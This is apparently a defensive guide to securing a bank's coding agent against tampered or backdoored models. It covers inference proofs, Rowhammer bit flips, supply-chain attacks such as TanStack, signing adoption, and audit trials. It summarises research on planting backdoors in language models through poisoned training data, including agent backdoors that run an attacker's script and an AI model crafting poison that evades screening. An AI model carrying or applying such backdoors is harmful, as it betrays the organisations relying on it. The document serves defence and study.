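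The difficulty is the cost of producing the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the prover has to redo the calculation in an exact form of arithmetic that GPUs were not built for, and account for every intermediate value. Their survey supplies the first three rows here:

| System | Model | Main hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Server processor | 0.69 to 0.94 seconds |
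| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | A100 GPU | 0.39 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | H100 GPU | 0.019 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | H100 GPU | 0.009 seconds |

The systems run on different machines and prove slightly different things, so the table gives only a rough comparison. FlashProve also benefits from a model that uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token. *Sable* (2026) adjusts for this and puts FlashProve at 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter per token, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM. Newer hardware accounts for only part of this improvement. Attestable began selling proofs in August, though noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company called its figures alpha results and limited requests to 16,000 tokens.

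Anthropic released FlashProve in November with colleagues from several universities and the company StarkWare. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its performance figures. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as serving the reply.

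At that price, a host that proved one reply in a hundred would nearly double its GPU bill. The bank would do better to ask for proofs of important replies, such as a request to deploy code, and hold those actions until the proof arrives. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 17 tokens a second for a single request, so a proof covering 1,024 tokens, the most FlashProve accepts per request, would take about a minute. But a coding agent's prompt, with its list of tools and the file it is editing, would usually be much longer than that.

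Proving only part of the calculation takes less time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a small model's calculation into 47 parts and proves the first, the last and five others chosen at random. This took 22% of the time of a full proof, but it would have had an 11% chance of catching a host that cheated in just one of the 45 parts between the first and last. The proofs in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) take milliseconds to produce and check, but they rely on an assumption about how different models' internal values separate, whereas the slower systems rely on cryptography.

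Song's system also works by sampling, and it checks the calculation the host actually ran, whereas most full proofs cover an integer version of the model, which can give different text from the version in service. With its default settings, the system accepts a reply even if just under half of the calculation is wrong. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The design is meant to catch hosts that save money on a large scale, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a host that did the full calculation. A changed account number in a tool request is one such change, so an agent's owner shouldn't rely on this system to catch it.

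A proof of this kind does not identify the model by itself. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a proof can show only that some set of private weights produced the output. To link the proof to *fernhill-1*, Fernhill has to sign the commitment, and the bank has to check each proof against that signed value. The commitment would be a sensible addition to a model's signed claims once proofs become practical.

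### Bit flips in GPU memory

If the bank runs the model itself, it avoids these problems with hosts, but an attacker can still change the weights after loading, for example with Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips. The attacker's program rapidly and repeatedly reads certain rows of memory until electrical charge leaks from a neighbouring row and a stored 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse. The program never writes to the victim's data, so ordinary access controls don't stop it.

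In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They produced eight bit flips across the four memory banks they attacked. They used these flips against five image-recognition models, and a single flip cut a model's accuracy by 56% to 80%.

One flipped bit can do so much damage because it can change a weight's exponent, which sets the size of the number. A 16-bit weight has five exponent bits, and flipping the highest from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so that 0.01 becomes about 655. That value then swamps the others in every calculation that uses it.

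For the attack to work, the attacker must run programs on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's weights into a vulnerable memory row, and error correction must be off. Lin and colleagues did not test language models or agents. A model damaged this badly would more likely produce nonsense than send the bank's mailbox to a stranger, and staff would notice. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which bit flips planted backdoors in models, which would be a much more serious threat to an agent, but their own experiments only reduced accuracy.

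The obvious defence is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. Some cloud providers let customers turn ECC off, and customers may want to because on cards with GDDR memory it can slow the GPU and use some of the memory. The bank should keep ECC on and set the start-up script not to load the model if it is off. Lin and colleagues left attacks on GPUs with ECC for later work, so their results don't show that ECC is sufficient. Giving the agent a GPU that no other customer can use prevents attacks that depend on sharing the GPU.

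The bank can also hash the weights again while the model is running, since they shouldn't change between requests. Hashing on the GPU makes this practical. Spoczynski and Melara arrange the digests in a tree so that a program can recheck one part of the model at a time. The digests in Fernhill's manifest may not work for this, because the loading program often rearranges or converts the weights. The checker should instead hash the weights in memory right after a verified load and compare later digests with that one.

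Repeated hashing detects a change only after it has happened. With a check every ten minutes, an altered model could control the agent for almost that long, which is enough time for the agent to deploy a fix. SILK's approach of verifying weights whenever the chip reads them would remove this delay but needs hardware support. Until such chips are available, the bank should log each successful check. If a check fails, the bank should stop the agent, withdraw its credentials, and review everything it has done since the last successful check.

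## When the signed model is itself malicious

If *fernhill-1* already contains a backdoor when Fernhill signs it, the bank can carry out every check correctly and its agent will still start with a backdoor and three working credentials. The strongest criticism of model signing is that it cannot prevent this, and the criticism is correct. A valid signature can even do harm if staff take it as a reason to look no further. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which the altered libraries went undetected for months, partly because they had a valid signature.

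A harmful model can get a genuine signature if the producer is dishonest, if an honest producer trained it on poisoned data, or if an intruder has taken over the release pipeline (the automated jobs that build, sign and publish each release).

### A dishonest producer

After a report of malware in November 2024, PyPI, the main public index of Python software, found that the maintainer of the aiocpa package had been adding disguised code that sent users' credentials to a Telegram bot. Checking the publisher's identity would not have helped, because the maintainer was the rightful publisher.

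Here the bank's protection depends on which signers it trusts. A company with a contract and a reputation has more to lose than someone who opened an account last week, and a signature makes it hard for the company to deny having released the model. A keyless signature from a free email address gives much less protection, because the person behind it can disappear.

### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building websites, with millions of downloads a week. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. Each malicious version had valid provenance, a signed record naming the project's real repository and release job.

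InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's own account. A day earlier, the attacker had proposed a harmless-looking change to the code. One of TanStack's automated jobs ran the attacker's files with the project's privileges, and they planted malware in a cache that several jobs shared. When the maintainers later merged unrelated changes, the release job loaded the malware, which took the job's short-lived identity token from memory and used it to publish the compromised packages.

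Keyless signing had left the attacker no long-lived npm token to steal, but whoever controlled the release job could still sign as TanStack. The malware also copied itself into other projects whose credentials it found and reached more than 170 packages. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, calls it the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid provenance.

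Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack had no internal alert and later acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the project's tests.

### SLSA's explanation

Several reports, including Kurmi's, described the packages as having provenance at Build Level 3 of SLSA, the specification for software build records. SLSA disputes this in its own account of the attack. The records were cryptographically valid, but npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires isolation:

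- One build can't plant files in a cache that another build uses.
- No build step can reach the platform's signing secrets.
- No build can influence the environment of a later one.

The TanStack attack broke all three rules, so a platform that enforced them would have stopped it. This is a fairly good defence of the specification, but it doesn't help a consumer who saw "Level 3" and believed it. The bank should ask Fernhill which build service it uses and whether that service meets the isolation rules.

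Provenance does stop some attacks. An impostor who uploads a package under a similar name can't produce a provenance record from the real project's repository, and a consumer who requires a particular builder and repository will reject anything built elsewhere. Neither check would have caught the TanStack packages, because the builder, repository and job were all the expected ones. According to SLSA, once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted job, "no amount of policy on the resulting attestation recovers from that".

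Both jobs that published malware failed because their tests failed, yet new packages appeared. This clue was outside the provenance, and standard verification tools don't check for it. SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed job publishes something, which takes little effort and which Fernhill could set up for its own releases.

SLSA also has newer requirements for recording who reviewed and approved each source code change. Those records probably would not have helped here, because the malware came in through the cache and not through an approved change.

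### From packages to models

These were software packages, but the same attack can work on a model's release job. Sigstore recommends that training jobs sign models with the same kind of identity token that the TanStack malware stole. If Fernhill's release job loads a poisoned cache, the malware can edit the chat template before the job computes the manifest. The signature will then cover the edited template, and the log entry will name Fernhill's real job.

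The change might also be harder to spot than TanStack's. Kurmi compared two versions of one TanStack package and found that the malicious one had 124 files instead of 101 and was 3.2 MB instead of 0.87 MB. Changing one character in a chat template adds no files and probably breaks no tests.

In May, the worm infected software packages from Mistral, a French company that publishes open models, through a developer's computer. Mistral (2026) found no effect on its wider infrastructure. The infected Python package, which customers use to connect to Mistral's models, was available for about three hours and started a credential stealer when a program loaded it on Linux. An agent with that package installed could have had its credentials stolen even if the bank had verified the model correctly.

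Fernhill should sign in a separate job that runs nothing except the signing tool, uses no shared cache and starts only after the tests have passed. To confirm that it has the right files, the job should check them against the signature Fernhill made at the end of training.

### How little poisoned data is enough

An honest producer with a secure pipeline can still sign a backdoored model if someone has tampered with the training data. Large models learn from text collected across the public web, where anyone can post.

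*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of a model's training text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

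The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text, the fixed share used in earlier work, would have required about 155,000 such documents.

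The test has important limits. Gibberish is easy to teach and would be of little use to a thief. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier studies had found harder to plant. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch to German. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the effect of a different kind of poison depended on its share of the training examples rather than their number, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

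Getting documents into the training data also takes some effort. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of being included. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant text on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which the paper describes as feasible with automation.

A newer experiment is closer to the bank's situation. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on web text that was 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. When the trigger was a kind of file path that an agent might meet in ordinary work, the largest agent tried to download and run an attacker's script in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. The rate for a single attempt would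 be lower. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure over 32 attempts was 10.5%.

The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general tests, so Fernhill's usual testing would have found nothing. But poisoning 0.1% of the training data takes a lot of text. At the lowest rate, 2,500 documents, the rare string triggered the backdoor in only 1.4% of requests, and that result comes from a single training run. It is still unproven that a few hundred documents could plant a data-stealing backdoor in a leading model.

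### Screening the training data

Producers screen their data for harmful content, but two studies from late 2026 show that this can fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write training data that would make a small research model misbehave while passing a screen similar to those Anthropic uses. The AI model succeeded after enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured the attacking model by letting it practise against the screen, and the screen is only one of several defences.

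Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned data had little or no effect when they trained small models on it alone, but created a backdoor once they added clean data of a similar kind. In one harmless version, the model never answered in German after training on the poison alone. After they added enough clean examples, it answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the trigger and to no prompts without it. A producer who tests a suspect dataset by training on it separately could therefore clear it wrongly, so Fernhill needs to test the finished model as well.

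### Tracing and recalling bad releases

Signatures don't prevent any of this, but they make a bad release much easier to trace once somebody finds it. If the bank's agent misbehaves and the model has no signature, the culprit could be Fernhill, the hub, an intruder in the bank's storage or a stranger who uploaded a copy. If the files still match Fernhill's signature, the bank can concentrate on Fernhill's data, staff, pipeline and keys, and on anything that could have changed the model after loading.

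Investigators used this kind of evidence in December 2024, when an attacker published four malicious versions of ultralytics, a popular Python package for image-recognition models. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how they separated two methods of attack:

1. They looked up the releases in Sigstore's transparency log and in PyPI's own records of signed claims.
2. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had valid claims from the project's release job. The malware must therefore have been in the source code or have entered during the build, and investigators later traced it to a poisoned cache.
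3. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no such claims and matched no activity in the repository. The attacker had uploaded them directly with an old password-like token that the project had never revoked.

Without the records, all four would have looked alike, and the project might have fixed the cache but left the token active. The fake Mistral package showed the same sign as the second pair. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the repository contained no code change or release job for version 2.4.6.

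A consumer can turn this into a rule that accepts only releases from the project's own pipeline:

| Malicious releases | Came through the project's pipeline? | Would the rule have blocked them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Yes | No |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | No | Yes |
| 84 versions of TanStack packages | Yes | No |
| Mistral's Python package 2.4.6 | No | Yes |

For models, the equivalent is to reject an unsigned release from any producer that normally signs, such as Fernhill, rather than assume the producer forgot.

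Signatures also make a recall possible. Once Fernhill identifies the bad release, it can publish the root digest, and every customer can search for that exact model, whatever name it has on their servers. If Fernhill also signed a list of the datasets it used, it can find every other model trained on the poisoned dataset. Hubs can help by blocking downloads. PyPI (2024) lets administrators quarantine a suspect project so that people can't easily install it.

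A recall can be slow, though. The TanStack malware reached two employees' computers at OpenAI and stole some credentials from code repositories that also held the certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI reported no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but it replaced them. Revoking the old certificate would make macOS block new downloads and launches of apps signed with it, so OpenAI gave Mac users about a month, until 12 June, to update first.

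Apple's system could enforce that revocation on every Mac. OMS has nothing similar, so each customer has to block a withdrawn model for itself. A recall also cannot recover data that a model has already leaked.

### Controls for the remaining risk

The bank needs other controls for the period before anyone discovers that a signed model is bad. They cover the three routes unevenly:

| Control | Dishonest producer | Poisoned training data | Hijacked pipeline |
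|---|---|---|---|
| File scanning | Finds known kinds of malicious code | Finds nothing, because the files are normal | Finds added code |
| Backdoor detection | Finds some backdoors in the weights | Finds some backdoors in the weights | Helps only if the attacker changed the weights |
| Waiting period | Helps if other users notice | Rarely helps | Helps most here |
| Several signers | Helps if the others test the model | Helps if the others test the model | Helps if the others don't rely on the pipeline |
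| Least privilege | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

### File scanning

Scanners look for malicious code in a model's files or in the software around it. The best evidence for them here is the TanStack attack, which was detected by an automated package scanner made by StepSecurity, Kurmi's company. StepSecurity sells security tools and so has an interest in reporting this, but TanStack also credited it with the discovery.

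Pearcy argues that signing and scanning should be used together, because a scan describes a file at one moment and a signature shows that the file hasn't changed since. This is sound advice, even though Pearcy's employer, HiddenLayer, sells a model scanner and helped develop OMS. The SolarWinds example is weaker support for scanning than it looks, because Pearcy offers no evidence that a scanner would have found that malware.

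The bank should scan the verified directory, including the chat template and any Python code, before adding its own signature. It should also compare each release with the last one and ask Fernhill about any unexpected file. Hugging Face's scanners missed the fake Qwen2 models, whose malicious code was ordinary Python, so a clean scan is only modest reassurance, and it provides no evidence about the weights.

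### Backdoor detection

Tools that look for backdoors in the model itself have improved, but none has shown that it works across the large models that agents use. These are some of the 2026 results:

| Method | Tested on | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's trigger scanner | Language models | 36 of 41 backdoored models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar's rescaled score | Small language models | 50 of 50 backdoored models | 0 of 6 clean models |
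| *TokenScanner* | Adapters for image generators | 96.55% of backdoored adapters | 10.95% of clean adapters |
| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Six open language models | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts on clean models |

The first row comes from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft's scanner first lets the suspect model generate text freely, because a model often memorises its poisoned examples and may repeat the trigger. This works less well when the trigger is a topic or a tone instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger.

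The zeros in the last column come from small samples, so they don't rule out a high false-alarm rate. With no false alarms among 13 clean models, the true rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. With none among six, it could be 39%. Khilar had wrongly flagged two of those six before adjusting the score for differences in how the models were trained.

*TokenScanner* (2026) shows why the false-alarm rate matters. If one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, scanning 1,000 adapters would produce about 109 false alarms and probably one real detection, and someone would have to investigate them all.

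The method in the last row, from *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), needs no access to the weights. It feeds a model's replies back to it as new prompts and checks whether the backdoor appears. At a success rate of 2.16% per attempt, a 95% chance of finding a trigger would take about 138 attempts, if each attempt were independent. But about one clean model in five would produce a false alarm over that many attempts, and the method found nothing on one of the six models.

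The bank can use these tools to decide which models to examine more closely, but it shouldn't give a model the cloud key just because the model passed.

### Waiting before adoption

The bank can wait a few days before installing a new release, so that other people have time to find problems. Waiting has almost no downside, and there is good evidence from software that it works. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) shows that three of the malicious Ultralytics versions stayed available for about 12 hours, one hour and eight hours. Mistral's infected package lasted about three hours. A two-day wait would have avoided all of them.

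When the TanStack attack happened, OpenAI was introducing a setting that refuses very new packages. The two affected computers didn't have it yet, and OpenAI says the setting would have prevented the download.

The wait helps only if someone else inspects the release in the meantime. Security companies scan popular packages within minutes, but few people test a model's weights for backdoors, and a poisoned model might be in ordinary use for a year without any input triggering its backdoor. A week's wait would not have helped against SolarWinds, where the malware stayed hidden for months. The bank also needs an exception that lets a person approve urgent fixes immediately, or it will keep running a version with a known flaw during the wait.

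The bank should count the days from when it first saw the release on the hub. The signing time in the transparency log is less suitable, because an attacker could sign a model, keep it private for a week and then upload it.

### Several independent signers

The bank could require a second signature from someone outside Fernhill, such as a testing laboratory. If each signer would miss a bad model with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all *k* of them miss it is

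*P* = *p*ᵏ

If three signers each miss 20% of bad models, and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given bad model is 0.8%. If all three run the same scanner, however, they will tend to miss the same models, and the chance stays close to 20%. The bank should therefore ask what each signer did before signing. A signature from a hub that automatically signs every upload adds no protection against a malicious producer.

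For software, SLSA recommends independent rebuilders, who compile the same source code on their own machines. A poisoned cache at the original project doesn't affect their builds, so comparing the results would expose the tampering. Rebuilding works for quantised copies of a model but not for training, so an outside signer can usually test Fernhill's model but can't reproduce it.

Fernhill may be able to defend against a hijacked pipeline more simply, by requiring a member of staff to approve each release with a hardware key that the pipeline can't reach. The TanStack attacker needed only the release job's token, so a second key would have blocked the packages if npm or its users had required one. Nobody has tested how well this works for models, and it would fail if a tired employee approved every release without checking.

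### Least privilege for the agent

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its current task requires. Unlike the other controls, it doesn't depend on somebody recognising a bad model in time. Hu and colleagues recommend it for that reason, along with isolating the agent and asking a person to confirm risky commands, but they didn't test these defences against their backdoor.

OpenAI's experience partly supports this. The malware reached only the repositories that the two employees could open, and OpenAI found no effect on customer data or production systems. But those repositories held the signing certificates for its Windows, Mac and phone apps, which an ordinary development computer should not be able to access.

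The bank's first step is to split the agent's work. One agent reads the mailbox and writes a short fault report, and has no other access. A second reads the report and proposes a fix on a separate branch of the code, which it can't merge. A third program, with no language model in it, holds the cloud key and deploys a fix once a colleague has approved it. A backdoored model in the first agent could still write a misleading report, but it couldn't itself change the code or use the cloud key.

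The bank should also let the agents connect only to a short list of addresses. Hu and colleagues' backdoor had to download a script from the attacker's server, so this rule would stop it unless the attacker could put the script on an allowed site. The rule would do less against a model that leaks data through the bank's own email, so the agent that reads the mailbox shouldn't be able to send from it.

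Under these limits, the colleague has to read each change properly, and even a careful reader can miss a subtle flaw in the code. A bank that wants an agent to deploy fixes overnight unsupervised has to accept that a signed but malicious model could deploy harmful code unsupervised too.

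## Who signs models and how to audit a deployment

The bank can require a valid signature only if the producer signs the model. As of the end of 2026, NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue, but most other support for model signing is experimental or only planned.

| Organisation or tool | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's catalogue | OMS signatures on the models NVIDIA publishes there | In use since March 2025 |
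| IBM | OMS signatures on Granite models | Released, but labelled experimental |
| Red Hat | Tools for signing models and checking them on a cluster | Technology preview |
| Kaggle | Automatic signing at upload | Prototype in July 2025, described as working in July 2026 |
| Hugging Face | Signed changes to a repository | In use, but not a model signature |
| PyTorch and JAX, two frameworks for running models | A signature check before loading | Hoped for |
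| Ollama | A signature check at download | Hoped for |

### Producers that sign

NVIDIA says it first signed models in March 2025, but Maruseac says it was April. The difference could matter because the signature format changed in April, when version 1.0 of the signing tool came out. If a model NVIDIA signed around that time fails verification, the bank should check whether the signature uses the old format before suspecting tampering.

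NVIDIA's command-line tool lists the models in the catalogue with a column headed "Has Signed Version". A model could presumably have one signed version and several unsigned ones, so the bank should look for the "Signed" badge in the version history. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that the company has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face, but NVIDIA's signing commitment covers only its own catalogue.

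IBM warns that it may change how it signs Granite models in ways that break existing checks. It also writes the signer's identity two ways in its instructions, as "granite.preview@ibm.com" and "Granite.Preview@ibm.com". A checker that compares the exact text will accept only one of them, so the bank should test its settings on a genuine Granite model first. The tools in Red Hat's *Technology previews* are early versions for customers to try and comment on.

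When the host of OpenSSF's podcast asked about early adopters, Maruseac named only NVIDIA and Kaggle. Someone who wants a model from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek or Qwen should look for a signature file in the producer's own repository, then for a statement of which key or identity the producer used to sign it.

### Kaggle and Hugging Face

In July 2025, OpenSSF called the signing system on Kaggle an experiment and a prototype. A year later, Maruseac described it as if it were running, with Kaggle's upload software signing each model and its servers checking the signature. Neither account gives a launch date or the number of signed models, so the bank can't assume that any particular Kaggle model is signed until it finds the signature.

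Hugging Face has a different feature, commit signing. Each change to a repository is a commit, and git lets people put any name on one. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how users can sign their commits with GPG, an older signing program, and upload the public key to their account. The site then marks those commits "Verified". This ties a change to an account, but an intruder who took over the account could probably add their own key. Someone who downloads the files without git's history also has no signed commit to check.

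Few people used commit signing in its early days on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) found signed commits in 132 (0.21%) of the 63,182 model repositories it copied in August 2022. Hugging Face had confirmed the identity of 199 of 6,243 organisations, and only two of the 199 had a repository with signed commits.

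That count is more than four years old, and there doesn't seem to be a newer one. The site now hosts over 3 million models. For ordinary software, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the one for models, which counts repositories instead of commits. Some of the software signatures also come from GitHub, which automatically signs changes that people make on its website. Keyless signing, which Sigstore recommends for models, is still rare even for ordinary software. Together with other certificate-based signatures, it made up 0.02% of the signed commits.

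In June 2026, Hugging Face began letting automated build jobs publish models without a stored password-like token, according to its *Changelog* (2026). A job instead proves its identity through its login provider, much as it would for keyless signing. This leaves one less secret to steal and would make automatic signing easier to add, but Hugging Face announced no signatures with the change. Later *Changelog* entries cover passkeys and 3D previews and don't mention model signing either.

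A producer doesn't have to wait for Hugging Face, since an OMS signature is an ordinary file that anyone can upload with a model.

### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. KIberblick's *Nvidia kauft Hugging Face, jetzt unterschrieben* (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, if competition authorities approve it. Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need NVIDIA's hardware to use it. He also expects NVIDIA to help with the platform's safety, but didn't mention signing.

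The agreement therefore changes nothing for signatures yet. NVIDIA has a working signing system, so it could bring signing to Hugging Face, the largest hub. But more than 18 million people share models there, so signing them all in NVIDIA's name, as it does in its own catalogue, would show only that the hub had handled the files. Kaggle's method, which uses the uploader's identity, would suit the site better.

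The purchase would also put the signing and hosting of NVIDIA's models under one company. At present, if NVIDIA signs a model and the bank downloads it from Hugging Face, an attacker has to break into both companies' systems to replace the model and forge its signature. After the sale, that protection would depend on how well NVIDIA kept its signing keys separate from Hugging Face's systems.

### Why adoption is slow

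In November 2025, OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) said the question was no longer whether to adopt model signing but how quickly. That was optimistic, because a producer gains little from signing a model if nobody checks the signature, and most people don't seem to. The 12 practitioners whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on a model's popularity and commonly chose models from well-known companies such as Google and Meta. They cared who had made a model, but they were usually satisfied with a familiar name.

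Most tools don't require a signature either. Even with NVIDIA's own serving software, users have to check signatures manually in a separate process. Sigstore acknowledges that its signing tool leaves enforcement to the user. A script that uses Ollama can download a model in the background the first time it runs, so the user may never get a chance to check it. Maruseac would like Ollama to build the check in, and hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX will one day refuse to load a model that fails it. Built-in checks would probably do more for adoption than better instructions, because they would protect people who have never heard of model signing.

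The number of formats is another obstacle. Besides OMS, SPDX and C2PA, CoSAI discusses Amazon's own signing service and two general formats for signed data, PKCS#7 and COSE. CoSAI suggests software that translates between formats. But a signature covers exact bytes, so a translator can't rewrite a signed claim and keep the original signature valid. It has to pass on the original or sign a new version itself, and if it signs a new version, the bank must trust the translator. Some producers may also prefer to wait for the second version of OMS, which is on the way.

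All this makes it hard for any consumer to be the first to require signatures. If the bank refused every unsigned model today, it would rule out many of the models its staff want to use. It could start with the few agents that hold important credentials, check their models as well as it can, and then sign those models itself.

### CoSAI's three maturity levels

CoSAI divides the adoption of model signing into three levels. At the first, basic artifact integrity, an organisation signs a model as a sealed package. The second, signature chaining and lineage, links each model's signature to those of the models and other components it came from. At the third, the organisation also signs structured claims about how it made and tested a model, and applies automated rules to those claims to control what may run.

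The paper sets no test for reaching a level. An auditor could reasonably ask for this evidence:

| Level | Evidence from a producer | Evidence from a consumer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | A valid signature on every current release, and a published identity to check it against | For a random sample of running agents, a record of which model passed, when, and whose signature it had |
| 2. Chaining and lineage | Signed claims that connect a chosen model to its sources | A trace from a running model back to the original producer, and a list of every running model that came from a given original |
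| 3. Claims and policy | Signed build records and test results for a chosen release | A log showing that the system refused a validly signed model because a required claim was missing or unacceptable |

The auditor should choose the models, because an organisation that picks its own examples will pick ones that work. A written policy isn't enough evidence for any level.

An organisation might not reach the levels in order. Mikhalev's cluster, which refused a signed model because of its licence, already does part of what the third level requires, but its four tests don't trace a model's ancestry. A company at the third level may also receive models from suppliers at the first. The bank should decide in advance what access an agent loses when it runs such a model. For example, the bank might let the agent run a model that has only a basic signature, but withhold the cloud key.

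The scheme's weakness is that its first level is mostly about making signatures. A company could sign everything it releases, call itself level 1, and run other people's models without checking any of them.

### Laws and official guidance

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a binding rule on model signing. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. The article doesn't mention digital signatures, so providers can choose other methods. A signature alone wouldn't satisfy it, because a poisoned model can have a valid signature.

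The bank's software agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the act, though one that judged customers' creditworthiness would be. Most of the act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so the bank should confirm which date applies. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but again doesn't mention signatures.

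NIST's 2024 guide to secure development of generative AI, SP 800-218A, recommends that producers supply digests or digital signatures for a model and its components. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends using digital signatures and checksums to confirm where each component came from and that it is intact. Neither document is law, but a customer can require the same steps in a contract.

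CoSAI goes too far when it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature can help Fernhill show that someone altered a harmful copy after release, but it is evidence against Fernhill if the model was already harmful when Fernhill released it.

### Six trials for a deployment

The bank can find out whether its checks work by trying to get a bad model past them. It should use a test system with the same loading service, settings and storage as the real one, and give the agent dummy credentials. The auditor first starts the agent with the genuine model, because a broken checker that rejects everything would otherwise pass most of the trials. For each trial, the auditor then takes a fresh copy, changes one thing and starts the agent in the usual way, since running the verification command by hand would test only the command.

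| Trial | What the auditor does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alter one byte | Changes one letter in the chat template, then separately one byte near the end of the largest weights file | The model doesn't load, and the log names the changed file |
| 2. Add a file | Puts a harmless adapter in the model's directory | The model doesn't load, because the manifest doesn't list the adapter |
| 3. Remove the signature | Deletes the signature file | The model doesn't load, and the system doesn't fall back to an unsigned one |
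| 4. Use an untrusted identity | Signs the unchanged files with the auditor's own key or login | The signature is valid, but the system rejects the signer |
| 5. Present an old version | Supplies a withdrawn release with its original signature | The signature check passes, but the version pin or the list of withdrawn models blocks it |
| 6. Swap files after the check | Replaces the chat template once the check has passed, before the server reads it | The swap fails, or the server detects it, or the server uses the copy it has already checked |

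In each of the first five trials, the agent should also receive no credentials, and the bank's staff should get an alert. The auditor needs to confirm the reason for each refusal, because a crash could look like a successful check even if no check took place. The loading program may crash if the altered byte is in the part of a weights file that describes its layout, so it is better to alter a byte that leaves the model working.

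The second trial can fail if the system checks only the files it needs, because it may then ignore the extra adapter. A signed manifest allows this partial check, which CoSAI considers useful, since a hub may offer the same weights in several formats. The bank can still download a single format, but it should copy the chosen files into an empty directory and reject anything else it finds there.

For the third trial, a bank that uses Sigstore's Kubernetes add-on should also try starting the agent without the label that triggers the check. The cluster should refuse to start it.

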